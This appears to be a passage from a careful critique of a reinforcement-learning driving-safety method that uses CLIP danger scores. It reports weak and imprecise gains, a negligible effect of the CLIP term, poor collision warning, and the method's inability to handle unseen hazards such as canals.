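The improvement on Medium disappeared, and a new one appeared on Hard. The two evaluations also used different trained policies and numbers of runs, so the change has no single identifiable cause. The 12-percentage-point improvement on Hard is imprecise, because two sets of policies trained with the same settings differed by about 8 points there. Neither evaluation shows that the method transfers to new scenarios, because the scenarios were not held out.

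The September analysis also found no evidence for the proposed mechanism. The CLIP term in the multiplier update was typically about 0.001, while the difference between cost and budget was about 15. Removing the CLIP term changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036 in any run. A better image model would not solve the main problem, because the update averages scores over thousands of steps and loses the timing of a warning.

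Tetteh and Fleming then checked whether CLIP's scores gave any warning of collisions on a simulated race track. They calculated the probability that a step between 1 and 40 steps before a collision had a higher danger score than other steps. This probability would be above 50 percent if the score gave a useful warning, but it ranged from 20 to 46 percent. The score for safe driving also fell before collisions, but within an episode this fall predicted collisions only slightly better than the time since the start did. The researchers did not repeat the test in the driving settings in the table.

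The gain on Hard therefore more likely came from the reward bonus, possibly because it made the car less active. With CLIP, 29 percent of drives had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5 percent without it.

None of these experiments included a new kind of hazard. CLIP may well recognise a canal, but someone would have to write a description of that danger before training. The trained policy receives neither the camera image nor CLIP's scores, so CLIP can't help the car avoid a canal if the car encounters one after training.
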